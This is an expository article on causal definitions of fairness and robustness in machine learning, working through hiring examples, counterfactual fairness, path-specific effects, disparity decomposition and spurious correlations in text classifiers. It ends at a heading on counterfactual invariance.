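# Causal definitions of fairness and robustness in machine learning, and whether language models can be tested against them

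## What a causal model adds to a statistical comparison

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which different treatment must be justified. One way to study this is to compare groups, for instance the shares of men and women whom a hiring system recommends. Under a causal definition, which applies to individuals, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person's sex or race been different. Causal definitions of robustness have the same form and cover any feature that should make no difference, such as the layout of a résumé. Most work on causal fairness concerns systems that take a table as input and return one prediction. Language models take and return text, so it is less obvious how to test them against such a definition.

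Suppose a firm uses software to score job applicants. At first the software works from a table of each applicant's sex, years of relevant experience and test result. It computes a score S for each applicant and shortlists everyone above a cut-off. Let A be 0 for women and 1 for men. Let Ŷ be 1 for applicants on the shortlist and 0 for the rest, and let Y be 1 for applicants who would do well in the job and 0 for the rest.

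### Comparing the groups

A group fairness metric is a condition on observed rates. Demographic parity holds when the system shortlists the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "given that". Equalized odds holds when the shares are equal among applicants who would do well, and equal again among applicants who would not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

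Calibration swaps prediction and outcome. Among applicants with the same prediction, the same share of each group must turn out to do well:

P(Y = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = v) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, Ŷ = v), for v = 0 and v = 1

A firm rarely learns Y for the people it rejected, so in hiring even these rates are partly guesswork. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, also write the metrics as statements of independence. Demographic parity means that Ŷ is independent of A, equalized odds means that Ŷ is independent of A given Y, and calibration means that Y is independent of A given Ŷ.

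When base rates differ, meaning that one group contains a larger share of people who would do well, the metrics cannot all hold. Suppose that 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants would do well, and that in both groups the system shortlists 80% of those who would and 20% of those who would not. Equalized odds holds. But the shortlist has 56 men and 44 women, so parity fails, and 86% of the shortlisted men would do well against 73% of the shortlisted women, so calibration fails. Dropping the parity requirement does not resolve the conflict between the other two. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can meet three conditions together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal: the score is calibrated within each group, positive cases have the same average score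 in each group, and so do negative cases. The conditions can hold approximately only if one of those situations holds approximately, and the theorem also applies to scores based on human judgement. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, take the conflict between calibration and equalized odds as known and study how far relaxed versions can hold together.

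The theorem explains how critics and defenders of COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, could both be right. Critics showed that its errors affected Black and white defendants unequally, while defenders showed that its scores were calibrated.

None of these rates shows how a gap arose. In the hiring example, the software might deduct points for being a woman. It might ignore sex and reward experience, which the women in the pool have less of. Or the strongest women might have applied elsewhere. These problems have different remedies, but any of them could produce the same figures of 56 and 44.

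### A model of how the score arises

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that give each variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that nobody observes. A probability distribution over the background factors completes the model. One full setting of them corresponds to one individual, since it fixes everything about that person that the model covers. For the hiring software, with invented numbers and with X for years of experience, two equations are enough:

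X = 4 + 2A + U₁

S = 30 + 5X + 4A + U₂

Being a man adds two years of experience on average, perhaps through fewer career breaks. The software adds five points per year of experience and four more if the applicant is a man. U₁ stands for everything else that shaped the applicant's career, and U₂ stands for the rest of the file, such as the test result. The causal graph shows these equations as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect: A → X, X → S and A → S. A missing arrow is also an assumption, namely that there is no direct effect.

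The structural equations in a causal model look like regression equations, but they also describe what would happen if someone intervened. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, describe a regression equation as a summary of the data that carries no causal assumption. An intervention that sets X to 7, written do(X = 7) in Pearl's notation, replaces the equation for X with that constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This rule assumes that the other equations still hold after the intervention. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy and note that real systems can violate it.

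The equations in a causal model let us calculate counterfactuals. For example, if Nadia is a woman with seven years of experience and a score of 70, we can work out what her score would have been had she been a man.

1. Infer the background factors (abduction). From the first equation, U₁ = 7 − 4 = 3. From the second, U₂ = 70 − 30 − 35 = 5.
2. Change the attribute (action). Set A = 1.
3. Recompute (prediction). Experience becomes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 years, and the score becomes 30 + 45 + 4 + 5 = 84.

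Her score would have been 84 instead of 70. Four of the fourteen extra points come directly from A, and ten come from the two additional years of experience. Changing only the sex column from 0 to 1 and rerunning the software would give 74, because the experience column would still contain a 7. That number is legitimate, but it measures only the effect of sex with experience held fixed.

Pearl and colleagues work through the same steps for a student called Joe. In their model, doubling his homework raises his exam score from 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. In both examples, the evidence determines the background factors exactly. Usually the evidence is consistent with several values of these factors, so the first step gives probabilities for those values and the last step gives a distribution of scores.

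Step 3 reuses the values from step 1. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that the standard method assumes the actual and hypothetical worlds share their background conditions and differ in a causal law. So the male Nadia keeps U₁ = 3 and U₂ = 5. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether a real person's background could stay the same if her sex changed.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

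Suppose the firm advertised through a veterans' network whose members are mostly men with long careers, so that the men in the pool have on average one more year of U₁ than the women. The men's average score is then 5 × (2 + 1) + 4 = 19 points higher than the women's. This is the observed association, which anyone can compute from the table. If an intervention set A to 1 for the whole pool, and then to 0, the average score would differ by 14 points. The remaining five points are due to who applied and are not an effect of sex on the score.

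Nadia's own difference is also 14, but only because the model is linear, so the effect is the same for every applicant. In general, an average effect can differ from an individual counterfactual. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. On average, guessing heads instead of tails has no effect on your winnings. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

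The same problem as with the coin arises in hiring. Suppose an ideal experiment finds that half the applicants reach the shortlist when A is set to 0, and half when A is set to 1. This could happen if sex makes no difference to anyone, or if it makes a difference to everyone, with half the applicants succeeding only as women and the other half only as men. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because each applicant goes through it with only one value of A, so the other outcome is never observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A larger sample does not help, because it still doesn't show how the two outcomes are linked for the same person, and Wang and colleagues stress that even randomized experiments cannot recover this link.

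A causal model fills the gap with assumptions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual by the three steps, and warns that the answer depends strongly on how the background factors enter the equations. Nadia's 84 is therefore only as reliable as the two equations used to compute it. This matters for counterfactual fairness, which requires each individual's actual and counterfactual predictions to agree.

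The firm can run the software on any row, including one with A = 1 and nine years of experience. But nobody can look up whether nine years is the right number to enter.

### Reading a causal graph

A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. It carries association between them unless it is blocked. Holding a middle variable fixed blocks the path, unless that variable is a collider, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path until it or one of its effects is held fixed.

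A mediator is a variable on a path of arrows from cause to effect, as experience is in A → X → S. Comparing men and women with equal experience blocks that path, which in the example leaves the four points that sex contributes directly.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For example, schooling would be a confounder if it affected both an applicant's religious beliefs and her score. Religion and score would then be associated even if religion had no effect on the score, and in that case comparing applicants with equal schooling would remove the association.

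Selection occurs when the variables under study affect which cases enter the data, so every analysis of that data holds a collider fixed. If women apply only when they are highly qualified and men apply regardless of qualification, sex and qualification are associated among applicants even if they are unrelated in the population.

Data alone often cannot show which graph is right. For example, religion affects the score through schooling in the graph religion → schooling → score, but has no effect on it in religion ← schooling → score. Both graphs imply that religion and score are independent given schooling, and this is their only implication that can be tested with the recorded data. Wang and colleagues call such graphs Markov equivalent. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data or further assumptions about the form of the equations.

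### From a table to a résumé

Now let the firm replace its software with a language model, a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text. The firm sends it a prompt containing the résumé and an instruction to give a score from 0 to 100. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and from these the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A random draw according to those probabilities picks a token, which joins the end of the text, and the calculation repeats until the answer is complete. The same résumé might get a 70 on one run and a 74 on the next. (Always taking the most probable token removes most of this variation, but then the probabilities drop out of sight.)

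In structural form, with T for the text of the résumé:

T = g(A, X, U₃)

S = h(T, U₄)

U₃ covers how the applicant writes and what she chooses to mention, and U₄ is the random draws. If two résumés are each run once, their scores can differ because of the texts or because of the draws. A fair comparison therefore has to compare the probabilities, repeat the runs many times, or hold the draws fixed.

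A researcher can also choose whether to change T or A. Changing T might mean replacing "Nadia" with "Daniel" in the résumé and leaving every other word alone, an experiment that anyone with access to the model can repeat as often as they like. Changing A means asking what the résumé would have contained if the applicant's sex had been different. It might list nine years of experience instead of seven, and perhaps have different hobbies or a different tone. This second résumé is a counterfactual, and producing it requires an account of how sex shapes careers and the way people describe them.

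The results can differ completely. If the four-point bonus for men is removed from the table example, changing the entry for sex does not affect the score, but changing the person still changes it by ten points. Whether that difference is unfair is a separate question, but a test that edits only the name cannot detect it.

Pearl and colleagues face the same choice in a hypothetical lawsuit by Mary, who believes a company rejected her because she said in her interview that she is gay. They treat the interviewer's perception of her orientation, rather than her orientation itself, as the cause. That perception is simple to change hypothetically, by imagining that she never mentioned her orientation. Editing a résumé is the same kind of intervention, because it changes the information the reader has about the applicant.

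The table-based software supplied only the equation for the score, and the other equations came from the world. Plečko (2026), however, argues in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a generative model, such as a language model, can produce any of the variables from any of the others. Given a résumé with a name and no dates, it can fill in a plausible career. It does this using its own version of the equation for X, so the two-year gap between men and women in the applicant pool may be five years or zero in the model.

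## Causal definitions of fairness

Nadia would have scored fourteen points more if she were a man. Four of those points would have come directly from her sex, and ten from the longer career she would have had. Causal definitions of fairness differ mainly in how much of such a difference they forbid.

### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness forbids all of it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed the definition for any predictor Ŷ. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive if an intervention set the protected attribute to a. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

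P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every record x, every prediction y and any two attribute values a and a′. Here X stands for everything else on record about the person. Both sides start from the same facts, the person's actual attribute and record, and use them to infer the background factors, as in the abduction step of Nadia's calculation. Only then does the right-hand side change the attribute. In words, the prediction for this person must have the same distribution whichever group the person had belonged to.

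Any predictor that uses only variables A does not cause is counterfactually fair, because those variables keep their values when A changes. In the hiring model, U₁ and U₂ are such variables, so the score 50 + 5U₁ + U₂ is counterfactually fair. Nadia scores 70, and she would also score 70 as a man with nine years of experience. But a different man with Nadia's seven years of experience and the same U₂ has U₁ = 1 and scores only 60. Kusner and colleagues accept this kind of result because their definition compares a person with the same person in another group, not with someone else who has a matching record. An employer who thinks seven years of experience should count the same for everyone will want a weaker definition.

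Nobody observes the background factors directly. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor anyway:

1. Use only recorded variables that A does not cause. This takes little causal knowledge, but race and sex influence so much that few such variables may exist.
2. Assume a hidden variable that helps to cause the recorded ones, infer its distribution from each person's record, and predict from that.
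3. Assume that each recorded variable is a function of its recorded causes plus an error term, compute the error for each person, and use it as an input.

The assumptions grow stronger down the list, and in return the predictor gets more information about each person.

"Counterfactual Fairness" applies its definition to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from the entrance exam (the LSAT) and earlier grades. The paper treats both scores as affected by race and sex, which leaves no recorded variable safe to use. It therefore builds one predictor on a hidden variable called knowledge and another on error terms, the part of each score that race and sex do not predict.

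| Predictor | Inputs | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Both scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Both scores | 0.894 |
| Error terms | Scores with the part predicted by race and sex removed | 0.918 |
| Hidden variable | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors have errors about 5% and 6% larger than the full predictor's. To check the full and unaware predictors for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed the model with hidden knowledge was true, simulated students from it, and then simulated the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full predictor's predictions, and shifted the unaware predictor's less. Changing sex shifted both very little, because sex hardly affects either score in the fitted model.

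This check assumes that the model of knowledge is correct, so it can't show that it is. Kusner and colleagues answer that researchers normally test causal methods on simulated data that meet the assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives a law school no reason to trust the model for its own applicants. The hiring example shows how the selection of applicants can distort error terms. When the firm advertised through the veterans' network, the men in the pool had an extra year of U₁ on average. A regression of experience on sex in that pool would find a gap of three years, two due to sex and one due to who applied. A score built on the errors of that regression would give Nadia five fewer points if she were a man. The law school survey covers only people whom some school had admitted, so it could have a similar flaw.

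### Leaving the attribute out

Fairness through unawareness means that a predictor never sees the protected attribute. It is neither sufficient nor necessary for counterfactual fairness, though it is many people's first idea of a fair predictor. It is not sufficient because other inputs carry the attribute's influence, as experience did in Nadia's case.

To see why it isn't necessary, take an example from Kusner and colleagues. An insurer predicts accidents, Y, from a driver's taste for red cars, X. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of one race also like red cars, but have no more accidents than anyone else. With U for aggressiveness:

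X = αA + βU

Y = γU

A linear predictor that uses X alone charges more for red cars, so its prediction changes with A even though it never sees A. The best linear predictor that uses both X and A is

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

The predictor uses race to subtract the part of the car preference that comes from race. What remains depends only on aggressiveness, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.

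Including A as a predictor does not guarantee fairness either. Suppose race affects where people live, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. A regression that predicts arrests from neighbourhood and race will learn that influence of race and reproduce it in its predictions.

### Proxies and resolving variables

Counterfactual fairness treats every influence of A as a problem. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) instead labels variables by whether their influence is acceptable. Its main example is a dispute over admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. But women had applied more often to the competitive departments, and after adjustment for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's.

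Someone who accepts this explanation can call the choice of department a resolving variable, meaning one that A influences in a way we regard as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows leads from A to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. A direct arrow from sex to the admission decision is such a path.

This is a sceptic's rule, because it condemns every route that nobody has justified. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a lenient rule that condemns only routes through a proxy. A proxy is a variable that A influences and that should not affect the decision, such as a name or the languages a family speaks at home. With N for the name, a predictor shows no proxy discrimination if

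P(Ŷ | do(N = n)) = P(Ŷ | do(N = n′)) for all names n and n′

One practical advantage of this rule is that anyone can change a name on a form, while philosophers and statisticians dispute what it would mean to change a person's race.

Deleting the name from the file may not be enough. Suppose earlier employers reacted to applicants' names, so that experience depends on the name as well as on sex:

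X = αA + βN + U

Then the name influences any score that uses experience. The score λ(X − βN) removes that influence, but it needs the name as an input. Ignoring the name is enough only if it affects none of the other inputs. Unresolved discrimination raises a similar problem. In the linear case that Kilbertus and colleagues work through, a predictor without access to A can remove A's forbidden influence on a feature only by dropping the feature, which also removes the permitted influence.

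Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that observed data can't in general settle whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination, even when the resolving variables are agreed on. The proof uses two causal models that generate exactly the same data on the attribute A, the features, the outcome and the best possible prediction. In the first model, A influences the outcome only through a resolving variable X₁, and the best predictor uses X₁. In the second, X₁ is the sum of A and another feature X₂, and the best predictor adds A to X₂ directly, so only here does the predictor show unresolved discrimination. The two models generate the same data only if their parameters are finely balanced. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that this is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because people who design predictors often set one influence to cancel another.

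### Path-specific fairness

Labelling whole variables as acceptable or unacceptable is coarse, because an employer might accept the part of sex's effect on experience that comes from the applicant's own choices but reject the part that comes from earlier discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, therefore define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along whole causal paths that someone has judged unacceptable.

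The formal tool is a nested counterfactual, Y(a, M(a′)), which is the outcome if the attribute were a while the mediator M took the value it would have had under a′. Real interventions sometimes produce this combination. For example, smoking exposes people to both smoke and nicotine, so a nicotine patch gives someone the nicotine of a smoker and the smoke exposure of a non-smoker. In hiring, the nearest equivalent is an experiment in which researchers send employers identical résumés under different names.

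*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* contains a general recipe, which works for any list of routes. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) computes every variable twice with the same background factors:

1. Set A to its original value and compute all the variables in causal order.
2. Set A to the new value and compute them again. Where a cause reaches a variable along a listed route, use the cause's new value. Otherwise use its value from step 1.

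For Nadia, step 1 gives seven years of experience and a score of 70. If the list contains only A → S, step 2 keeps her experience at seven years and adds the bonus, for a score of 74. If the list contains only A → X → S, step 2 raises her experience to nine years and leaves out the bonus, for a score of 80. If the list contains both routes, her score is 84 and the requirement becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out this special case.

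Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, define a decision as fair to an individual if it matches the decision they would have received had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair causal paths only.

The two teams build fair predictors differently. Nabi and Shpitser fit a model under the constraint that the forbidden effect stays within chosen limits. To score a new person, they average over the mediators that the constraint involves, which discards the information in those mediators about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam correct the mediators instead. If the two-year gap in experience comes from past discrimination, their method takes one group as the baseline, here women, and replaces a man's nine years with the seven he would have had as a woman. It also adjusts anything that depends on experience, such as seniority, but only for those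 two years. This preserves the differences among men and among women. In the linear case, the correction is a subtraction. For more complicated data, a neural network infers the background factors, and the correction can be no better than that inference.

Nabi and Shpitser tried their method on COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida. They permitted race to affect predicted reoffending through prior convictions but not directly. In an unconstrained model, the odds of predicted reoffending would have been 1.3 times as high if a white defendant had been Black. Keeping this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Dropping race instead lowered it to 64.0%.

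They estimated a ratio of 2.1 for the COMPAS score itself, although race is not one of its inputs, and concluded that the tool is severely discriminatory. That conclusion depends on a causal graph with only one mediator, prior convictions. An effect counts as "direct" if it passes through none of the recorded mediators. COMPAS also uses information that the dataset lacked, including defendants' family history and social status, so any effect of race through those inputs counts as direct. A graph with more mediators would attribute some of that effect to other paths.

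### Who decides, and business necessity

The data don't show which routes to permit. Nabi and Shpitser call this choice domain-specific and give the example of a strength test, whose results are influenced by sex. A construction firm may reasonably use the results, but an accounting firm could not reasonably do so. They would forbid both firms to consider how many children an applicant has. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise makes the choice depend on ethical standards and on what the variables mean in their setting.

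People can agree on a causal graph and still disagree about which paths are fair. In the Berkeley admissions example, Kusner and colleagues would accept the path from sex to admission through choice of department if that choice is under the applicant's control. Someone who believes schools steer girls away from certain subjects could use the same graph and consider that path unfair.

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) propose that engineers measure the effects, and that social scientists, policymakers, lawyers and experts in the field interpret them against society's norms. In many cases, part of that interpretation is already written into law. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of the attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more. An American appeals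 court described the central question in employment cases as whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser translate this as a comparison of Y(1, M(0)) with Y(0), which is the direct effect. Disparate impact also covers indirect effects, as well as associations that are not effects of the attribute.

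Business necessity is the main limit on disparate impact liability. An employer may use a criterion that disadvantages one group if the criterion is related to the job and the business needs it. In causal terms, the employer is asking to use a particular causal path. This translation is imperfect because courts judge practices, such as a particular test, and one practice can lie on several paths. The employer must prove the necessity. An analyst who labels a path "permitted" is making a legal claim that a court could reject.

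*Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes two degrees of permission, weak and strong business necessity. Both let a score reflect the attribute's effect along a route, but only as strongly as the real outcome does. If graduates do somewhat better in the job, a score may favour them by that much. When a firm then applies a cut-off, it can widen the gap between groups, because a small difference in scores becomes a yes for one applicant and a no for another. Weak necessity forbids any disparity that the cut-off adds along the route, while strong necessity allows it.

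*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) addresses the conflict between group metrics by placing demographic parity and a form of calibration at opposite ends of a spectrum. Demographic parity is suitable when no causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome counts as a business necessity, and calibration is suitable when all of them do. Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity is a separate dispute, which depends on what can be inferred from the data.

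### Splitting a disparity into its parts

An analyst who permits some routes needs to know how much each one contributes to a disparity. The total effect of A can conceal this. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company in which women perform one unit better than men and an executive, through unconscious bias, adds one unit to each man's salary. The two effects cancel, so each woman earns exactly what she would earn as a man. The salaries are counterfactually fair even though the executive underpays women for their work.

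Counterfactual fairness also ignores differences that A does not cause. Under the score 50 + 5U₁ + U₂, the men from the veterans' network still average five points more than the women. Plečko and Bareinboim consider this a serious limitation. Their example is a lender that rejects applicants by postcode when postcode and race are associated for historical reasons.

Their remedy starts from the standard fairness model, a template that sorts all variables into four groups: the attribute A, the outcome Y, the mediators M, which A may influence, and the confounders Z, which A does not influence. A and Z may be associated for reasons outside the model. In the COMPAS data, for example, Z holds age and sex, and M holds earlier offences and the severity of the charge. The analyst doesn't need to know how the variables within M, or within Z, affect one another.

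The model yields three effects, which Zhang and Bareinboim introduced in 2018. In the version that Plečko and Bareinboim use:

Direct = P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0)

Indirect = P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0)

Spurious = P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1)

The direct effect moves members of group 0 to A = 1 but leaves their mediators alone. The indirect effect runs in reverse: it starts from A = 1 and moves only the mediators back to what they would be under A = 0. The spurious effect sets A = 1 for everyone and compares the two groups as they are, so what it picks up is their different backgrounds. The observed gap is then

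P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = Direct − Indirect − Spurious

In a hypothetical example with no confounding, a firm hires from two groups. Graduates make up 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The firm hires 50% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates in group 0, and 40% of graduates and 10% of non-graduates in group 1.

| Hiring rates of | Share of graduates of | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | Group 0 | 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38% |
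| Group 1 | Group 1 | 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22% |
| Group 1 | Group 0 | 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28% |

The gap is 22 − 38 = −16 points. The direct effect is 28 − 38 = −10 points, which is what group 0 would lose if the firm applied group 1's hiring rates to it. The reverse indirect effect is 28 − 22 = +6 points, which is what group 1 would gain from having as many graduates as group 0. With no confounding, the spurious effect is zero, so the gap equals the direct effect minus the reverse indirect effect, or −10 − (+6) = −16. The firm has to justify ten points of the gap if the job requires a degree, and all sixteen if it doesn't.

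The reversal isn't needed in this example, where the direct effect and the forward indirect effect of −6 add up to the gap, because a degree raises the hiring rate by 30 points in both groups. Suppose the firm hired 20% of the non-graduates in group 1 as well. The gap would be −10 points and the direct effect −6. The forward indirect effect would still be −6, so adding the two would give −12. The reverse indirect effect would be +4, and subtracting it from the direct effect would give the correct gap, −6 − (+4) = −10.

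Even within a single effect, a population average can hide differences between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim construct a startup where young women are 20 points less likely to get a job than young men, and older men are 20 points less likely than older women. The direct effect is zero in the population as a whole, but it favours men by 3.6 points among female applicants and by 20 points among young applicants. In another of their examples, an indirect effect and a spurious effect of 14 points each cancel, so the overall gap between men and women is zero and a regulator that checked only for demographic parity would find nothing wrong.

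### What each estimate assumes

The 28% in the hiring example is not a rate that anyone observed. It combines the hiring rates of one group with the educational profile of the other, and an analyst can calculate it because of assumptions about the graph. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. Under the standard fairness model, the general formula is

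Σ P(Y = 1 | a₁, z, m) × P(m | a₂, z) × P(z | a₃)

where the sum runs over all values of z and m. The outcome rates come from group a₁, the mediators from group a₂ and the backgrounds from group a₃. With different choices of a₁, a₂ and a₃, the formula gives every term in the decomposition. Plečko uses an extended form of it for generated text, in which some of the factors come from a language model and others from the real population.

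| Quantity | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|
| Observed gap | The records represent both groups |
| Total effect and spurious effect | Z accounts for all association between A and Y that A does not cause |
| Direct and indirect effects | Also, no unrecorded variable affects both M and Y, and Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′) given Z |
| Effect along one route among several mediators | Also, the order of the mediators, and no unrecorded common cause that would mix the routes |
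| Counterfactual fairness for an individual | The equations themselves, including how the background factors enter them |

All but the last of these also require enough data to include people from both groups at each combination of z and m that matters. The independence of Y(a, m) and M(a′) is an odd assumption because it relates an outcome in one hypothetical world to a mediator in another. No experiment can observe both for the same person, so the assumption has to be justified by argument.

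The gap between group effects and individual fairness is large. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that, whenever A has mediators, the data and a complete causal graph are not enough to identify the individual quantity. In their salary example, performance is M = −A + U, where A is 1 for men and U is as likely to be positive as negative. Reversing the sign of U for men only changes neither the distribution of performance among men nor the graph. But a man who performs well compared with other men now has a U that, had he been a woman, would have made him perform badly compared with other women. As a result, almost nobody's salary is the same under both values of A, whereas everyone's is in the original model.

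Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that counterfactual fairness is hard to use for detecting bias in practice, since an outsider rarely knows the equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments, and they ask users to treat a model as a provisional conjecture. They still argue for making the conjecture because weaker guarantees can allow unfairness to individuals, which an average effect of zero can hide, as in the shortlist experiment. Both positions seem right, since the individual definition expresses what many people want from fairness but is also the hardest to check.

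### When the graph is uncertain or confounded

The 28% figure is unreliable if an unrecorded trait, such as ambition, affects both who gets a degree and whom the firm hires. The figure assumes that people who would have a degree only if they were in group 0 would have the same 40% chance of being hired as group 1's existing graduates if they were in group 1 and had a degree. But they might be less ambitious than those graduates.

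Nabi and Shpitser suggest several responses when the data do not identify an effect. The best is to measure the missing variable, or something close to it. Another is to limit a broader effect that the data do identify and that includes the forbidden route. This works only if the influences along all the included routes have the same sign, since otherwise they could cancel. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from the graph until the formula applies, which they call "redefining success". If the true graph contains a deleted arrow, a correction based on the edited graph may leave the discrimination in place.

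A further option is to calculate bounds, the smallest and largest values consistent with the data. With ambition unrecorded and nothing else assumed about degrees, the rate that the table put at 28% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the direct effect could lie anywhere from −38 to +62 points. Those limits are useless. But one more assumption narrows them a lot: that nobody would have a degree in group 1 and lack one in group 0. Then 40% of people would hold a degree in either group, 20% only in group 0, and 40% in neither. If all of them faced group 1's treatment with group 0's education:

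- those with a degree in either group would contribute 16 points, because the firm hires 40% of them;
- those with a degree only in group 0 would contribute between 0 and 20 points, because nobody has seen how the firm treats them as graduates in group 1;
- those with no degree in either group would contribute between 0 and 6 points, because the firm hires 6 points' worth of non-graduates from group 1 and any number of those could come from here.

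The rate therefore lies between 16% and 42%, and the direct effect between −22 and +4 points. Most of that range suggests discrimination, but it includes zero, so discrimination isn't established. *PC-Fairness* (2019) automates the calculation of such bounds for path-specific effects on individuals. It groups people into types by how every variable would respond to each possible setting of its causes, then searches the mixtures of types that could have produced the data for the smallest and largest effects.

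Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. The simplest version assumes that the factor changes everyone's chances by the same amount. The error it causes is then that amount multiplied by the difference in how common the factor is between the groups. To explain away the direct effect of −10 points, a background factor that raises the chance of a job by 25 points would have to be 40 points more common in group 0 than in group 1, among people with the same education (0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10). The calculation does not provide an estimate, but a reader who knows the industry can judge whether any such factor exists.

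Neither technique helps if the arrows in the causal graph are in doubt. If membership of group 1 lowers the chance of getting a degree, the six points in the hiring example are an indirect effect. If instead the region where people grew up influences both their group and their education, the same six points are spurious, and a law or policy may treat them differently. The analyst can report the split under each plausible graph. For prediction, Kusner and colleagues point to a method some of them developed, which trains one predictor to be approximately fair under several competing causal models. The method protects people only if one of those models is close to the truth.

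## Causal definitions of robustness

Some features besides race and sex should also have no effect on a prediction. For example, software that judges whether a film review is favourable should give the same answer whoever directed the film. A model without this property can still do well on test data, because irrelevant features are often correlated with the right answer there. It fails on data where that correlation doesn't hold.

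### Spurious correlations

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple classifier on film reviews and found that it counted the word "Spielberg" as a sign of praise, since many of Steven Spielberg's films had good reviews. To the classifier, the name of the action star Steven Seagal was a stronger sign of a negative review than the word "failure". This doesn't reduce accuracy while new reviews resemble the old ones, but if Spielberg made a bad film, the classifier could mistake complaints for praise. Similarly, if a filter for abusive comments learns to associate the names of ethnic groups with abuse, because abusers often target those groups, it will flag harmless comments about them.

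In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), Wang and Culotta tested classifiers on reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the verdict, and accuracy fell by 10% to 37%. They then made extra training examples by replacing words such as "boring" with their opposites and reversing the label. Training on these examples raised accuracy by 12 to 25 percentage points.

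It is tempting to define a spurious feature statistically, as any single word that predicts the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows with a toy grammar why this doesn't work. Each sentence in the grammar names a dish and gives an opinion of it, as in "the pizza was delicious". The label is the sentiment, which depends only on the words after the dish. The grammar produces the four combinations with these probabilities:

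| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 20% of those about sushi are. The dish therefore helps predict the label but has no effect on it, because changing "pizza" to "sushi" leaves the sentiment the same. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α would be negative, and a classifier that relied on the dish would usually be wrong.

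A word can also affect a sentence's sentiment without being correlated with it. Suppose that positive sentences are half "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", and that negative sentences are half "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". Then "delicious" and "wasn't" are each equally common in both groups, so neither word predicts the sentiment by itself. Yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that researchers can't use correlations to identify the features that threaten robustness unless they also know how the text and the label are related.

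### Counterfactual invariance

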